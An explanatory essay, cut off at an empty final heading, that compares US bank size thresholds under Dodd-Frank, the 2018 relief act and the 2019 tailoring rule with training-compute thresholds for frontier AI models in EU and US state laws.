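# Bank size thresholds as a precedent for AI compute thresholds

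## What a size threshold does, for banks and for AI models

Governments often use size to decide who must follow the strictest rules. Since 2010, United States law has put banks under closer supervision once their total assets pass a fixed dollar amount. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have used a similar threshold for artificial intelligence, giving developers extra duties when the computation used to train a model passes a fixed number of operations. The bank rules are older, and Congress and the regulators have already revised them once, so they offer a record that the AI rules do not yet have.

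*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares AI thresholds with bank size thresholds to show how a threshold can narrow a regulator's attention to a few firms. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and it came out in June 2025. The report says that American banks with $250 billion or more in total consolidated assets are "designated as 'systemically important ..." and so face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

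The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010, applies its stricter regime automatically to any bank holding company (a parent company that owns banks) above a dollar threshold. No official has to examine the bank and designate it. Other financial firms, such as insurers, come under the regime only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a federal body, designates them. Labonte and Perkins (2017) describe these rules in *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, a report for the research service of the US Congress. The threshold was $50 billion when they wrote, and the bill then before Congress, which raised it to $250 billion in 2018, kept the coverage automatic.

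The slip matters for anyone who wants to borrow from the bank rules. A bank that crosses an automatic threshold can dispute little except the arithmetic. An authority that designates a firm has to make a case about that firm, and the firm can challenge it in court, as nonbanks had done by 2017. The $250 billion threshold is a precedent for deciding coverage by a number, which is easy to apply but crude. It is little evidence of how well regulators judge individual cases.

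### Thresholds, proxies and two kinds of error

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Lawmakers are seldom worried about the quantity itself. Congress was worried about systemic importance, the degree to which one firm's failure would damage the wider financial system, which a balance sheet does not show directly. It used total assets, which every large banking group reports on a form, as a proxy, meaning an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Labonte and Perkins give the usual defence of this proxy. Size tracks complexity and interdependence imperfectly, but it is simpler and more transparent than either, and if it tracks systemic importance well enough, a dollar threshold is inexpensive and easy to administer.

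Any proxy produces two kinds of error: false inclusion, where the rule covers a firm whose failure would do little harm to others, and false exclusion, where it misses a firm whose failure would do a great deal. In 2017, some members of Congress complained of false inclusion, saying that the $50 billion line covered too many banks that posed no systemic risk. Raising the line answers that complaint, but it also releases any dangerous firm of the same size as the harmless ones. Moving the line reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both takes a better measure or a second one alongside the first. False inclusions are also easier to notice, because the firms affected know what compliance costs them and will say so, whereas a false exclusion may go unnoticed until the firm fails.

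A size threshold would be easier to set if firms fell into two obvious groups with a gap between them, but Labonte and Perkins looked for such a gap among American banks and found none. Their list for June 2017 has 38 banking groups, from CIT Group at $50 billion to JPMorgan Chase at $2,563 billion. Nine of the 38 are between $130 billion and $152 billion, each within a few billion dollars of the next. A threshold anywhere in that range would have separated banks of nearly the same size. Thresholds in general have this weakness, because most risks vary continuously and a threshold creates only two categories.

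### What total assets measure

A bank borrows money that its lenders can demand back at short notice, and lends it out for years. If it fails, its lenders lose money or have to wait for it, and if some of them are banks, their own lenders start to worry. A bank in trouble also sells securities quickly, which lowers the price of the same securities held by others. Its customers may lose their credit lines and their means of payment. Federal officials feared these effects in 2008. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, arranged for other banks to take over Wachovia and Washington Mutual, while the government offered Citigroup and Bank of America extra capital and guarantees on some of their assets. The stricter rules for large banks are meant to make such rescues unnecessary.

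Total consolidated assets are everything a banking group and its subsidiaries own or are owed, including loans, securities, cash and buildings, as reported to the group's supervisor. The total indicates how large a failure could be, but not where the group's money came from or how fast it could leave. For example, one group with $250 billion in assets might hold home loans funded by insured household deposits, while another of the same size holds traded securities funded by overnight borrowing from other financial firms. The threshold treats the two alike, although the second is much more likely to spread its troubles to other firms.

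How many firms a threshold covers also depends heavily on what the rule counts. In 2017 the Federal Reserve's stress tests covered, or were about to cover, 39 groups with more than $50 billion of assets in the United States, 12 of them the American arms of foreign banks. The requirement to write a resolution plan (a plan for winding the firm down safely) used the same $50 billion threshold but counted worldwide assets, and about 130 banks submitted plans when it took effect, more than three times as many. Legal form mattered too. Six holding companies of savings institutions, each with more than $50 billion of assets, were outside almost all of the regime because they were not bank holding companies.

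### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One such operation is, for example, the multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the quantity to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. For a language model a standard approximation gives the total:

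C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

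A model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters, trained on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens, uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP according to the formula. That is 60 per cent of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The model would cross that threshold if the developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens instead. With the same number of parameters, it would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used roughly a fifth of 10^26 FLOP.

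As with the banks, the total depends on what is counted. The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then refine a model with further training, and may use other models to generate training data for it. Published estimates usually omit this additional work, and the same article found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The EU total includes all activities meant to enhance the model before deployment, including generating synthetic data. So if the developer in the example used another 5 × 10^24 FLOP for such work, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the model would exceed the EU threshold with the same number of parameters.

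The argument for using a count of training operations to gauge danger is that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, in a fairly smooth relationship, and tend to be able to do more, though practical abilities are much harder to predict than the drop in errors. A more capable model can do more harm if misused. Developers can also estimate the count before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Still, it is easy to find dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss. MegaSyn, a drug design tool, normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that aim, it proposed tens of thousands of toxic compounds in less than six hours, including known chemical warfare agents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the case as evidence that not all risks come from large models.

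### AI compute thresholds in December 2026

By December 2026, one European law and three American laws had set thresholds based on training compute. A federal order had also set one but was no longer in force.

| Rule | Number | Second criterion | Duties triggered | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | None; the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds | Model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
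| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million, for most duties | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million, for most duties | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statement filed with the state | 1 January 2027 |
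| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million, for most duties | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Reports to the federal government on training, test results and safety measures | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked January 2025 |

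The European threshold is still 10^25, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the EU changed only other parts of the Act in July 2026. The duties took effect before the Commission could enforce them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

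The EU's AI threshold differs in legal form from the bank threshold. EU law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and may argue that its model is an exception. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), that argument must rest on what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The EU thus combines an automatic threshold with the case-by-case judgement that American law uses for nonbanks, and it gives the firm a chance to rebut the presumption that a large bank does not get under its own threshold.

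The state laws work more like the bank rule, in that they automatically cover any developer above the threshold, but they impose duties in two steps. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present text, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about the model on release and report critical safety incidents, in most cases within 72 hours. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois obligations as closely tracking those of California and New York, but Illinois also requires a yearly audit, which the other two states do not, according to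 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three states also limit their rules to foundation models, which the New York and Illinois texts define as models trained on broad data, general in their output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised biology model is therefore not covered, however much compute went into it, much as a savings institution's parent was not covered by the $50 billion threshold. Executive Order 14110 tried to address such models with a separate, much lower threshold for biological data, but the state laws have no equivalent.

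How long the state thresholds will last is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Illinois passed its law anyway, and by the summer of 2026 the same law firm was calling the three state laws a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

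Bommasani and colleagues did not recommend relying on a compute threshold alone. They concluded that training compute may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find the developers that deserve a closer look. Bank regulators faced a similar debate earlier and had actual failures to learn from. Congress changed the size threshold, and regulators then added other measures of risk. Updating a threshold helps when the number is outdated, but a measure that never captured the risk must be combined with others, however often it is updated. The comparison therefore depends on when size stopped being enough for banks and whether the same reason applies to compute.

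## The $50 billion line of 2010 and what it triggered

Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to write stricter rules, known as enhanced prudential standards, for every bank holding company with total consolidated assets of $50 billion or more. The version in force until 2018 appears in the US Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* (2017). The section's stated purpose was to prevent or mitigate risks to US financial stability from the distress, failure or activities of "large, interconnected financial institutions", but the threshold measured only a bank's size.

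### Which firms section 165 covered

The section applied to bank holding companies, and its rules generally covered the whole group, including subsidiaries that traded securities or sold insurance. It did not apply to banks without a holding company, and Labonte and Perkins found one such bank with more than $50 billion in assets in 2017. Congress barred a holding company from leaving the regime by selling its bank if it had $50 billion in assets at the start of 2010 and had taken public money under the 2008 bank rescue programme. This rule, which became known as the "Hotel California" provision, kept Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in the regime. Both were investment banks that had become bank holding companies during the crisis.

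The asset total left out clients' securities that a bank holds or manages, and promises that may become debts, such as a guarantee of a customer's payments. Both matter to a bank's risk. The economist Simon Johnson told Congress in 2015 that nine banks had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets in 2014, and that six of them would have exceeded $100 billion if the total had included such promises. Section 165 required regulators to take these promises into account when measuring a covered bank's capital, but not when deciding whether to cover the bank.

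Foreign banks faced the full set of duties only if they had $50 billion in assets in the United States, not counting their American branches. The Office of Financial Research, a Treasury body, found 13 branches and agencies of foreign banks that each held more than $50 billion but escaped some of the requirements.

The regime covered few banks but most of the largest. Better Markets' *Everything You Need To Know About the $50 Billion Threshold* (2015) put the number at 38 out of roughly 6,500 banks in the United States. On the June 2017 list that Labonte and Perkins compiled, the six largest of the 38 covered groups held almost two-thirds of the combined assets, while the five with less than $100 billion each held about 2 per cent.

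### The duties above the threshold

**Capital and stress tests.** Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Section 165 called for stricter capital requirements, and the Federal Reserve tied them to an annual stress test instead of simply setting a higher ratio at $50 billion. Each year it published hypothetical economic conditions and estimated each covered bank's losses under them. The harshest set for 2017 combined a severe global recession with trouble in corporate loans and commercial property. Each bank then submitted a capital plan, including its intended dividends, and had to show that it would still meet its capital requirements under those conditions. If the Federal Reserve rejected the plan, the bank could not pay dividends until it had an approved one. Covered banks also had to run their own tests twice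 a year.

**Liquidity.** A bank can have enough capital and still run out of cash. From January 2015, American banks above the threshold had to test their cash position every month and keep a buffer of assets they could sell quickly. Each bank designed its own test, but a second rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, was the same for all banks of a given class. It required enough easily sold assets to cover the net outflow of cash over 30 days if lenders withdrew their money. For example, a bank that expected $40 billion to leave and $10 billion to come in would need $30 billion of such assets.

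Each covered bank had to write a resolution plan explaining how it could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly, without extraordinary government support and without spreading its losses. The plan had to list who owned what within the group, what the group owed, and which firms it dealt with most. Some plans ran to tens of thousands of pages. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agreed that a plan was not credible, the bank had to rewrite it. If the bank failed to fix the plan, the regulators could raise its capital requirements or restrict its growth, and two years later they could order it to sell businesses. The regulators found fault with all eleven plans in the first wave, even after the banks had resubmitted them. In 2016 Wells Fargo became the first bank to be sanctioned over its plan.

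**Risk management.** A publicly traded bank holding company with at least $10 billion of assets needed a board risk committee with at least one expert in managing risk at large firms. At $50 billion, it also needed a chief risk officer.

Some duties had not been put into practice. Section 165 limited a covered bank's exposure to any single outside company to 25 per cent of the bank's capital, but the Federal Reserve proposed rules for this in 2011 and 2016 and had finished neither set by December 2017. The Act also allowed the Federal Reserve to limit a bank's debt to 15 times its equity if FSOC found that the bank posed a "grave threat" to financial stability, but FSOC had never made that finding.

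### How Congress arrived at $50 billion

The first draft of the reform had no size threshold. In November 2009 Senator Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, proposed a new agency that would examine financial companies, including banks, and designate those whose distress would threaten the American economy. The agency would have considered each company's debts, assets and links with other large firms. The draft attracted too little support to reach a vote. Dodd's bill of March 2010 kept case-by-case designation for nonbanks but automatically covered bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets.

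According to Mondaq's *Section 165 Revisited* (2014), first published by The Clearing House, a bank trade group, the figure came from another part of the same bill. That part would have left the Federal Reserve supervising only holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets and moved smaller ones to other agencies. The committee chose $50 billion because almost all groups below that size held the great majority of their assets in the deposit-taking bank, so that bank's supervisor could oversee the whole group. During the Senate debate, an amendment restored the Federal Reserve's authority over holding companies of every size. The figure was no longer needed to divide work between agencies, but it stayed in section 165.

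If The Clearing House's account is right, $50 billion was never an estimate of the size at which a bank's failure becomes dangerous. The Clearing House had an interest in saying so, since it wanted the Federal Reserve to rely less on asset thresholds, but its account rests on the Senate Banking Committee's own report, which confirms that the senators did not mean the threshold to identify dangerous banks. The committee explained in *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) that tightening the rules gradually above $50 billion was "intended to avoid identification of any bank holding company as systemically significant".

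The senators did not want a list because if the government names the banks whose failure it could not tolerate, lenders may conclude that it will rescue them. Lenders then charge those banks less interest and watch them less closely, which encourages the banks to take more risk. A low automatic threshold avoids this because it also covers many banks that nobody expects the government to save, and Congress deliberately accepted some false inclusion for that reason. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, praised the $50 billion figure on the same grounds in 2011.

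The plan only partly worked. In *Systemic Risk Designation Improvement Act of 2015* (2016), the House Financial Services Committee described the threshold as a "de facto designation" of every bank above it.

### Two banks of similar size

Labonte and Perkins examined whether every bank above $50 billion was systemically important. They found no gap in size near the threshold, and found that banks' riskier features do not rise steadily with their assets. Among the covered groups, loans made up from 6 to 73 per cent of assets, and deposits from zero to 91 per cent of liabilities. Some groups above $250 billion were mostly conventional lenders funded by deposits, while some much smaller ones were not. Raising the threshold would therefore not have separated traditional banks from the rest.

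They also compared size with the score that international regulators use to identify global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The score combines twelve indicators of size, links with other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business and how hard the bank would be to replace. A bank that scores above 130 is a G-SIB. Eight American banks were above that level at the end of 2015, but the four below were not.

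| Bank | Total assets, end of 2015 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One | $334 billion | 20 |
| M&T Bank | $123 billion | 7 |
| Northern Trust | $117 billion | 56 |
| Deutsche Bank Trust Corporation | $54 billion | 23 |

M&T was slightly larger than Northern Trust, but Northern Trust's score was eight times as high. Their businesses had little in common. M&T is a regional bank that takes deposits and lends to households and companies. Northern Trust is best known as a custodian, which holds securities for pension funds and other investors and handles the payments on them. Those securities do not count towards Northern Trust's total assets, but its clients could have trouble reaching their money if it stopped operating.

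Because the total score can hide a concentration in one activity, Labonte and Perkins also looked at each of the twelve indicators separately for 34 firms. Northern Trust had at least three times the median value on several indicators. Twelve firms, including M&T and Capital One, did not reach that level on any indicator, so if the indicators are sound, these firms were probably not systemically important. Capital One had almost three times M&T's assets. A $250 billion threshold would still have covered Capital One but not Northern Trust.

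The comparison is limited because the score measures importance to the world's financial system, whereas section 165 concerned the American one. A bank with little foreign business could score low and still matter at home. The data contain wide gaps only far above $50 billion. In June 2017 no group had assets between U.S. Bancorp's $464 billion and Morgan Stanley's $841 billion, and in 2015 no bank scored between Northern Trust's 56 and State Street's 148. These gaps are good evidence that a handful of banks stood apart from the others, but they do not show that every bank below them was harmless.

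### The dispute over the figure

Regional banks complained that they did the same work as small local banks on a larger scale, and that the rules were meant for Wall Street. The required plans and tests also cost banks near the threshold more relative to their size than they cost larger banks. At a House hearing in July 2015, Kini (2015) argued that no evidence suggested a bank with $49 billion "suddenly becomes systemically important" when it grows to $51 billion. This is true, but the same objection applies to any threshold. The House committee quoted a better argument from the law professor Richard Epstein. The largest covered banks were about forty times the size of the smallest, and he doubted that the failure of one of the smallest could destabilize the whole financial system.

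Several people who had made or enforced the rules came to agree that the figure was too low. In 2014 Tarullo, who had defended it in 2011, suggested $100 billion instead, because he no longer thought that banks between $50 billion and $100 billion needed resolution plans or the Federal Reserve's elaborate stress tests. Barney Frank, the former congressman after whom the Act is partly named, called the figure "arbitrary" in testimony the same year. "That was a mistake," he said in a November 2016 radio interview, which the ABA Banking Journal reported in *Dodd-Frank Author* (2016). "We should have made it much higher." He mentioned $125 billion and regretted that Congress had not linked the figure to inflation. His reason was that regional banks mattered a great deal for lending and jobs.

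Frank's alternative threshold would have been no easier to defend. In June 2017 it would have fallen among Northern Trust ($126 billion), Regions Financial ($125 billion) and M&T ($121 billion), and Regions and M&T had each scored only 7.

Defenders of the $50 billion threshold valued its certainty. Better Markets, which campaigns for strict financial regulation, warned in a 2018 edition of *Everything You Need To Know About the $50 Billion Threshold* against replacing an easily understood number with a "complicated, multi-factor and largely political process". Under a fixed threshold, a bank has no official to persuade that it is a special case. If officials decide which banks are covered, their standards may change with the agency's leadership, and they can never be certain that a bank is systemically important until it is in trouble. Banks still lobby under a fixed threshold, but they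 ask Congress to change the number, as they did here.

Case-by-case decisions would not have cost the government much. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, examined a 2015 proposal to designate banks individually and expected it to add $85 million to the federal deficit over ten years. That included $60 million for the officials' work and $25 million for extra losses from failed banks. But the office assumed that the assets under stricter rules would shrink by only about 5 per cent, so its estimate is of little use for judging what would happen if officials released many more banks, or the wrong ones.

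The low threshold also gave a margin of safety. The government lost money on its crisis investments in Ally Financial and CIT Group, two banks with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets that officials had not regarded as systemically important. The failure of a large regional bank can also cut off credit in the places it serves. Much of the dispute was therefore about the purpose of the rules. Covering M&T was probably an error if they were meant only to protect the national financial system, but it may not have been if they were also meant to protect taxpayers and local borrowers.

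### How far the Federal Reserve varied the duties

Epstein's objection is weaker because the Act required the Federal Reserve to treat a $50 billion bank differently from one with $2 trillion. The standards had to become stricter as risk increased, and the Federal Reserve could distinguish between banks by their riskiness, complexity, activities and size, among other things. It also had to ensure, as far as possible, that small changes in a bank's circumstances did not lead to "sharp, discontinuous changes" in the bank's duties.

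The Clearing House complained in 2014 that most of the rules applied uniformly to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. That was no longer a fair description by the end of 2017, when the rules differed between groups of banks. The middle group consisted of banks with at least $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure.

| Requirement | Other banks above $50 billion | Middle group | G-SIBs |
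|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Milder version | Full version | Full version |
| Limit on exposure to one company (proposed) | 25 per cent of capital | Stricter | Strictest |
| Minimum capital against all exposures, without adjusting for risk | No extra rule | 3 per cent | 5 per cent, to pay bonuses and dividends freely |
| Extra capital for systemic importance | None | None | At least 1 per cent |

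The capital rules in the last two rows came from Basel III, an international agreement, not from section 165. They probably burdened the largest banks more than most section 165 duties did, because they raised the cost of every loan, while a resolution plan costs roughly the same however much a bank lends.

For banks outside the G-SIB group, the Federal Reserve had mostly dealt with the crudeness of a single threshold by adding more thresholds. The main criterion other than size was foreign exposure, which would not identify a bank that relied on unstable funding at home. In 2017 the Fed also stopped judging the quality of capital planning at noncomplex banks below $250 billion and looked only at whether they had enough capital.

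The Federal Reserve could not have gone much further without Congress. On FSOC's recommendation, it could raise the $50 billion threshold for limits on exposure to one company and, on the most likely reading of an ambiguous text, for resolution plans. The Act did not let it raise the threshold for capital planning, liquidity rules or its own stress tests. It could make those duties lighter for a bank with $60 billion, but it could not exempt the bank from them.

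## How the line was raised in 2018 and other indicators were added in 2019

Section 401 of the *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018), which became law on 24 May, raised the general threshold for enhanced prudential standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in total consolidated assets. The Act left the Federal Reserve to decide how to treat most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve did so in 2019 with the tailoring rule, which sorts large banks by size and four other indicators of risk.

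### What section 401 changed

Banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets left the regime at once, according to *Regulatory Relief Bill Enacted* (2018), a guide to the Act by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The only duty they kept was to have a risk committee if they were publicly traded. Congress raised the threshold for that duty from $10 billion to $50 billion.

Banks with $250 billion or more in assets stayed in the regime automatically. G-SIBs of any size also stayed in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*. State Street shows why Congress needed the separate provision for G-SIBs. It had $238 billion in assets in June 2017, below the new threshold, but its G-SIB score at the end of 2015 was 148, above the cutoff of 130.

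Under section 401, the other banks between $100 billion and $250 billion would leave the regime after 18 months unless the Federal Reserve decided otherwise, whereas under the 2010 law they stayed in if it did nothing. Apart from the risk committee, the only major duty that Congress itself kept for these banks was the Federal Reserve's own stress test, which now had to be "periodic" instead of annual.

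To apply any other enhanced standard, the Federal Reserve has to meet a test with two parts, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), the text of the tailoring rule:

- It must determine that the standard is appropriate either to prevent or mitigate risks to US financial stability, or to promote the safety and soundness of the bank.
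- It must take into account the bank's capital structure, riskiness, complexity, financial activities and size, and any other risk-related factors it considers appropriate.

Supervisors use "safety and soundness" to describe whether a bank is well run and able to pay its debts. The test is fairly easy to meet because either purpose is enough, so the Federal Reserve does not have to show that a bank's failure would harm anyone beyond its own lenders and customers.

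While the bill was before Congress, the Congressional Research Service (2018) described this power as one to use on individual banks. The Act also lets the Federal Reserve apply a standard to a whole class of banks, which proved very important. The power covers only the duties in section 165. Most of the emergency powers that Dodd-Frank created for use against a dangerous bank are in other sections, and the Federal Reserve could not extend those powers to banks with less than $250 billion in assets.

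Of the 38 groups on the June 2017 list that Labonte and Perkins compiled, 12 had at least $250 billion in assets and five had less than $100 billion. The other 21, including nine American arms of foreign banks, were in between, so for more than half of the covered groups the effect of the Act depended mainly on what the Federal Reserve did next.

The House had considered two designs that relied less on size. One bill would have covered G-SIBs automatically and replaced the threshold for all other banks with case-by-case designation. Another, the Financial CHOICE Act, would have let a bank of any size out of the regime if it kept a leverage ratio (roughly, capital as a share of assets) of 10 per cent. Section 401 was a compromise between a numerical threshold and official judgement. It resembled an approach the House Financial Services Committee had quoted in 2016, which used assets as a "first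 screen" and then gave supervisors discretion based on a bank's business.

### The warning from 2008

Opponents of the bill, including Better Markets, replied that the Federal Reserve could already vary the duties of banks with assets above $50 billion, although it could not remove most of those duties.

A stronger objection was based on the financial crisis. While the bill was before the Senate, *Raising SIFI threshold to $250B ignores lessons of past crises*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepted a threshold of $100 billion but called $250 billion much too high. ("SIFI" stands for systemically important financial institution.) The article described three firms, with sizes between those two figures, that had needed emergency transactions in 2008.

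| Firm | Assets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Countrywide, a mortgage lender | $200 billion | Bank of America bought it to prevent its collapse. The resulting losses contributed to Bank of America's own rescue, which included $40 billion of federal capital. |
| National City, a regional bank | $145 billion | PNC bought it, with $7.7 billion of federal capital and $5 billion of tax benefits. |
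| GMAC, the financing arm of General Motors | $210 billion | The Federal Reserve let it become a bank holding company, which made it eligible for aid. It received $17.2 billion of federal capital. |

In February 2009 federal regulators also promised the 19 largest American banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets, whatever capital they needed to survive. The article concluded that "too big to fail" had in practice begun at $100 billion. It also argued that regional banks and the largest banks had made similar loans before every American banking crisis since 1980, and that trouble at a regional bank could therefore make lenders doubt the larger ones.

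These cases are good evidence that officials will not readily let a bank of $150 billion or $200 billion fail during a crisis. They are weaker evidence that such a bank could cause a crisis, because the whole system was already in trouble when officials acted. Even a $50 billion threshold would have missed two of the three firms beforehand if it applied only to bank holding companies. Countrywide was the holding company of a savings institution, and GMAC became a bank holding company only as part of its rescue.

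The article also predicted that the Federal Reserve would rarely use its discretion. A court had recently overturned FSOC's designation of the insurer MetLife, and the article said banks would cite that decision to demand a detailed cost-benefit analysis each time the Federal Reserve tried to cover one of them. This was a reasonable concern if the Federal Reserve had to proceed one bank at a time, but it wrote a general rule instead.

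### The tailoring rule and its four categories

The Federal Reserve proposed the rule for American banks in October 2018 and adopted the final version on 10 October 2019, about six weeks before the 18 months ended. Two companion rules, written with other regulators, applied the same categories to capital and liquidity requirements and to resolution plans. The rule sorts banks with at least $100 billion in assets as follows.

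| Category | A bank belongs here if it has |
|---|---|
| I | G-SIB status |
| II | At least $700 billion of total assets, or at least $75 billion of cross-jurisdictional activity |
| III | At least $250 billion of total assets, or at least $75 billion of nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | At least $100 billion of total assets, but none of the above |

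A bank that meets the criteria for more than one category goes into the strictest. The figures are averages over four quarters, so a brief increase does not necessarily move a bank into a stricter category. To move into a less strict one, the bank has to stay below the relevant figures in each of four consecutive quarters.

Some banks argued that the Federal Reserve could not create Category IV, because section 401 did not allow it to apply enhanced standards to a bank with less than $250 billion in assets and no risk indicator other than size. The Federal Reserve replied that size is one of the factors Congress told it to consider, and that the absence of other high indicators justified lighter standards but not a complete exemption.

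The rule also covers some firms that the old regime missed because of their legal form. It applies to savings and loan holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, unless they are substantially engaged in insurance underwriting or commercial activities. For foreign banks, the Federal Reserve now counts the assets of American branches when it decides which liquidity and risk management standards apply. Stress tests and capital requirements still depend only on the foreign bank's American holding company, which does not include those branches.

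### What each indicator measures

**Size** is total consolidated assets. A bank calculates it each quarter from daily or weekly balances, so shrinking for a single day cannot reduce it much. The Federal Reserve defended size as a measure of how many customers a failure would affect and how many assets the bank might have to sell quickly. It also reported that banks' trading assets, its measure of complexity, had a correlation of more than 90 per cent with their total assets between 2005 and 2018. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few giant banks with large trading businesses can produce a high correlation by themselves. The correlation also does not help a supervisor distinguish between two banks with $150 billion in assets each.

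**Cross-jurisdictional activity** is the sum of what a bank is owed by parties abroad and what it owes them. For example, a bank with $50 billion of foreign loans and $30 billion of foreign deposits has a total of $80 billion. The concern is that a bank operating in several countries is harder to run and wind down, because the law in one country may stop it from moving money to another. The indicator includes safe claims, such as deposits at foreign central banks, because the Federal Reserve wanted to measure complexity rather than the chance that a borrower will default. The indicator leaves out derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another price or rate. One commenter warned that banks could use derivatives to replace foreign business that counts toward the total.

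**Nonbank assets** are the assets of subsidiaries that are not banks, such as securities dealers, plus the group's investments in unconsolidated nonbank companies. A group with many such subsidiaries tends to have a more complicated structure, and some of these subsidiaries are less regulated than banks. The measure classifies assets by the subsidiary that holds them rather than by type, so a US Treasury bond counts if a brokerage subsidiary holds it but not if the group's bank does. Commenters objected that this gives supervisors little information about risk. The Federal Reserve answered that classifying assets by activity would be costly because banks did not report them that way.

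**Off-balance-sheet exposure** is a bank's total exposure minus its total assets. It includes derivatives and promises to lend, which the $50 billion threshold did not count. A promise to lend can turn into a loan at a bad time, because companies draw on their credit lines when other lenders withdraw. But none of the five indicators counts the securities that a custodian such as Northern Trust holds for its clients.

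**Short-term wholesale funding** is mainly money that a bank must repay within a year to financial firms and other large lenders. It also includes certain deposits placed through brokers. The bank multiplies each type of funding by a weight that reflects how easily it could disappear, so $80 billion on this measure can represent much more actual borrowing. Commenters wanted to subtract the cash and safe securities that a bank keeps to repay these lenders. The Federal Reserve refused because those assets might not be available in a crisis.

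One commenter tested the indicators against SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack after a steep fall in share prices. Only cross-jurisdictional activity and short-term wholesale funding were positively correlated with it. The Federal Reserve replied that SRISK leaves out the links between financial firms and the possibility that a single bank fails for its own reasons. Both points are fair reasons to consider SRISK an incomplete test, but they are not evidence that nonbank assets and off-balance-sheet exposure are good indicators.

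### Why $75 billion and $700 billion

Zywicki, a law professor writing for an institute with corporate donors, complains in *Regulatory Tripwires* (2026) that Congress and regulators often failed to explain why a particular number served their purpose. The Federal Reserve did explain the figures it chose in 2019, although some of its reasons were better than others.

The Federal Reserve chose $75 billion because that amount is a large share of the assets of any bank between $100 billion and $250 billion, from 75 per cent at the bottom of the range to 30 per cent at the top. Banks that reached $75 billion on an indicator also accounted for the vast majority of that indicator's total among banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve used the same figure for all four indicators largely to keep the rule simple, though $75 billion of nonbank assets is not obviously as dangerous as $75 billion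 of borrowing that lenders could withdraw within weeks.

The $700 billion threshold was based on one historical case, Wachovia, which had $780 billion of assets when another bank bought it in distress in 2008. Its losses had shaken the financial system, but one case cannot show that the danger begins at $700 billion rather than $500 billion. The choice made little practical difference at the time because $700 billion fell in the wide gap between Morgan Stanley and the next-largest group, and all six groups above that gap were already G-SIBs.

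The Federal Reserve set all these amounts in fixed dollars and promised to review them periodically. There were plans to raise them by 2026.

### What each category requires

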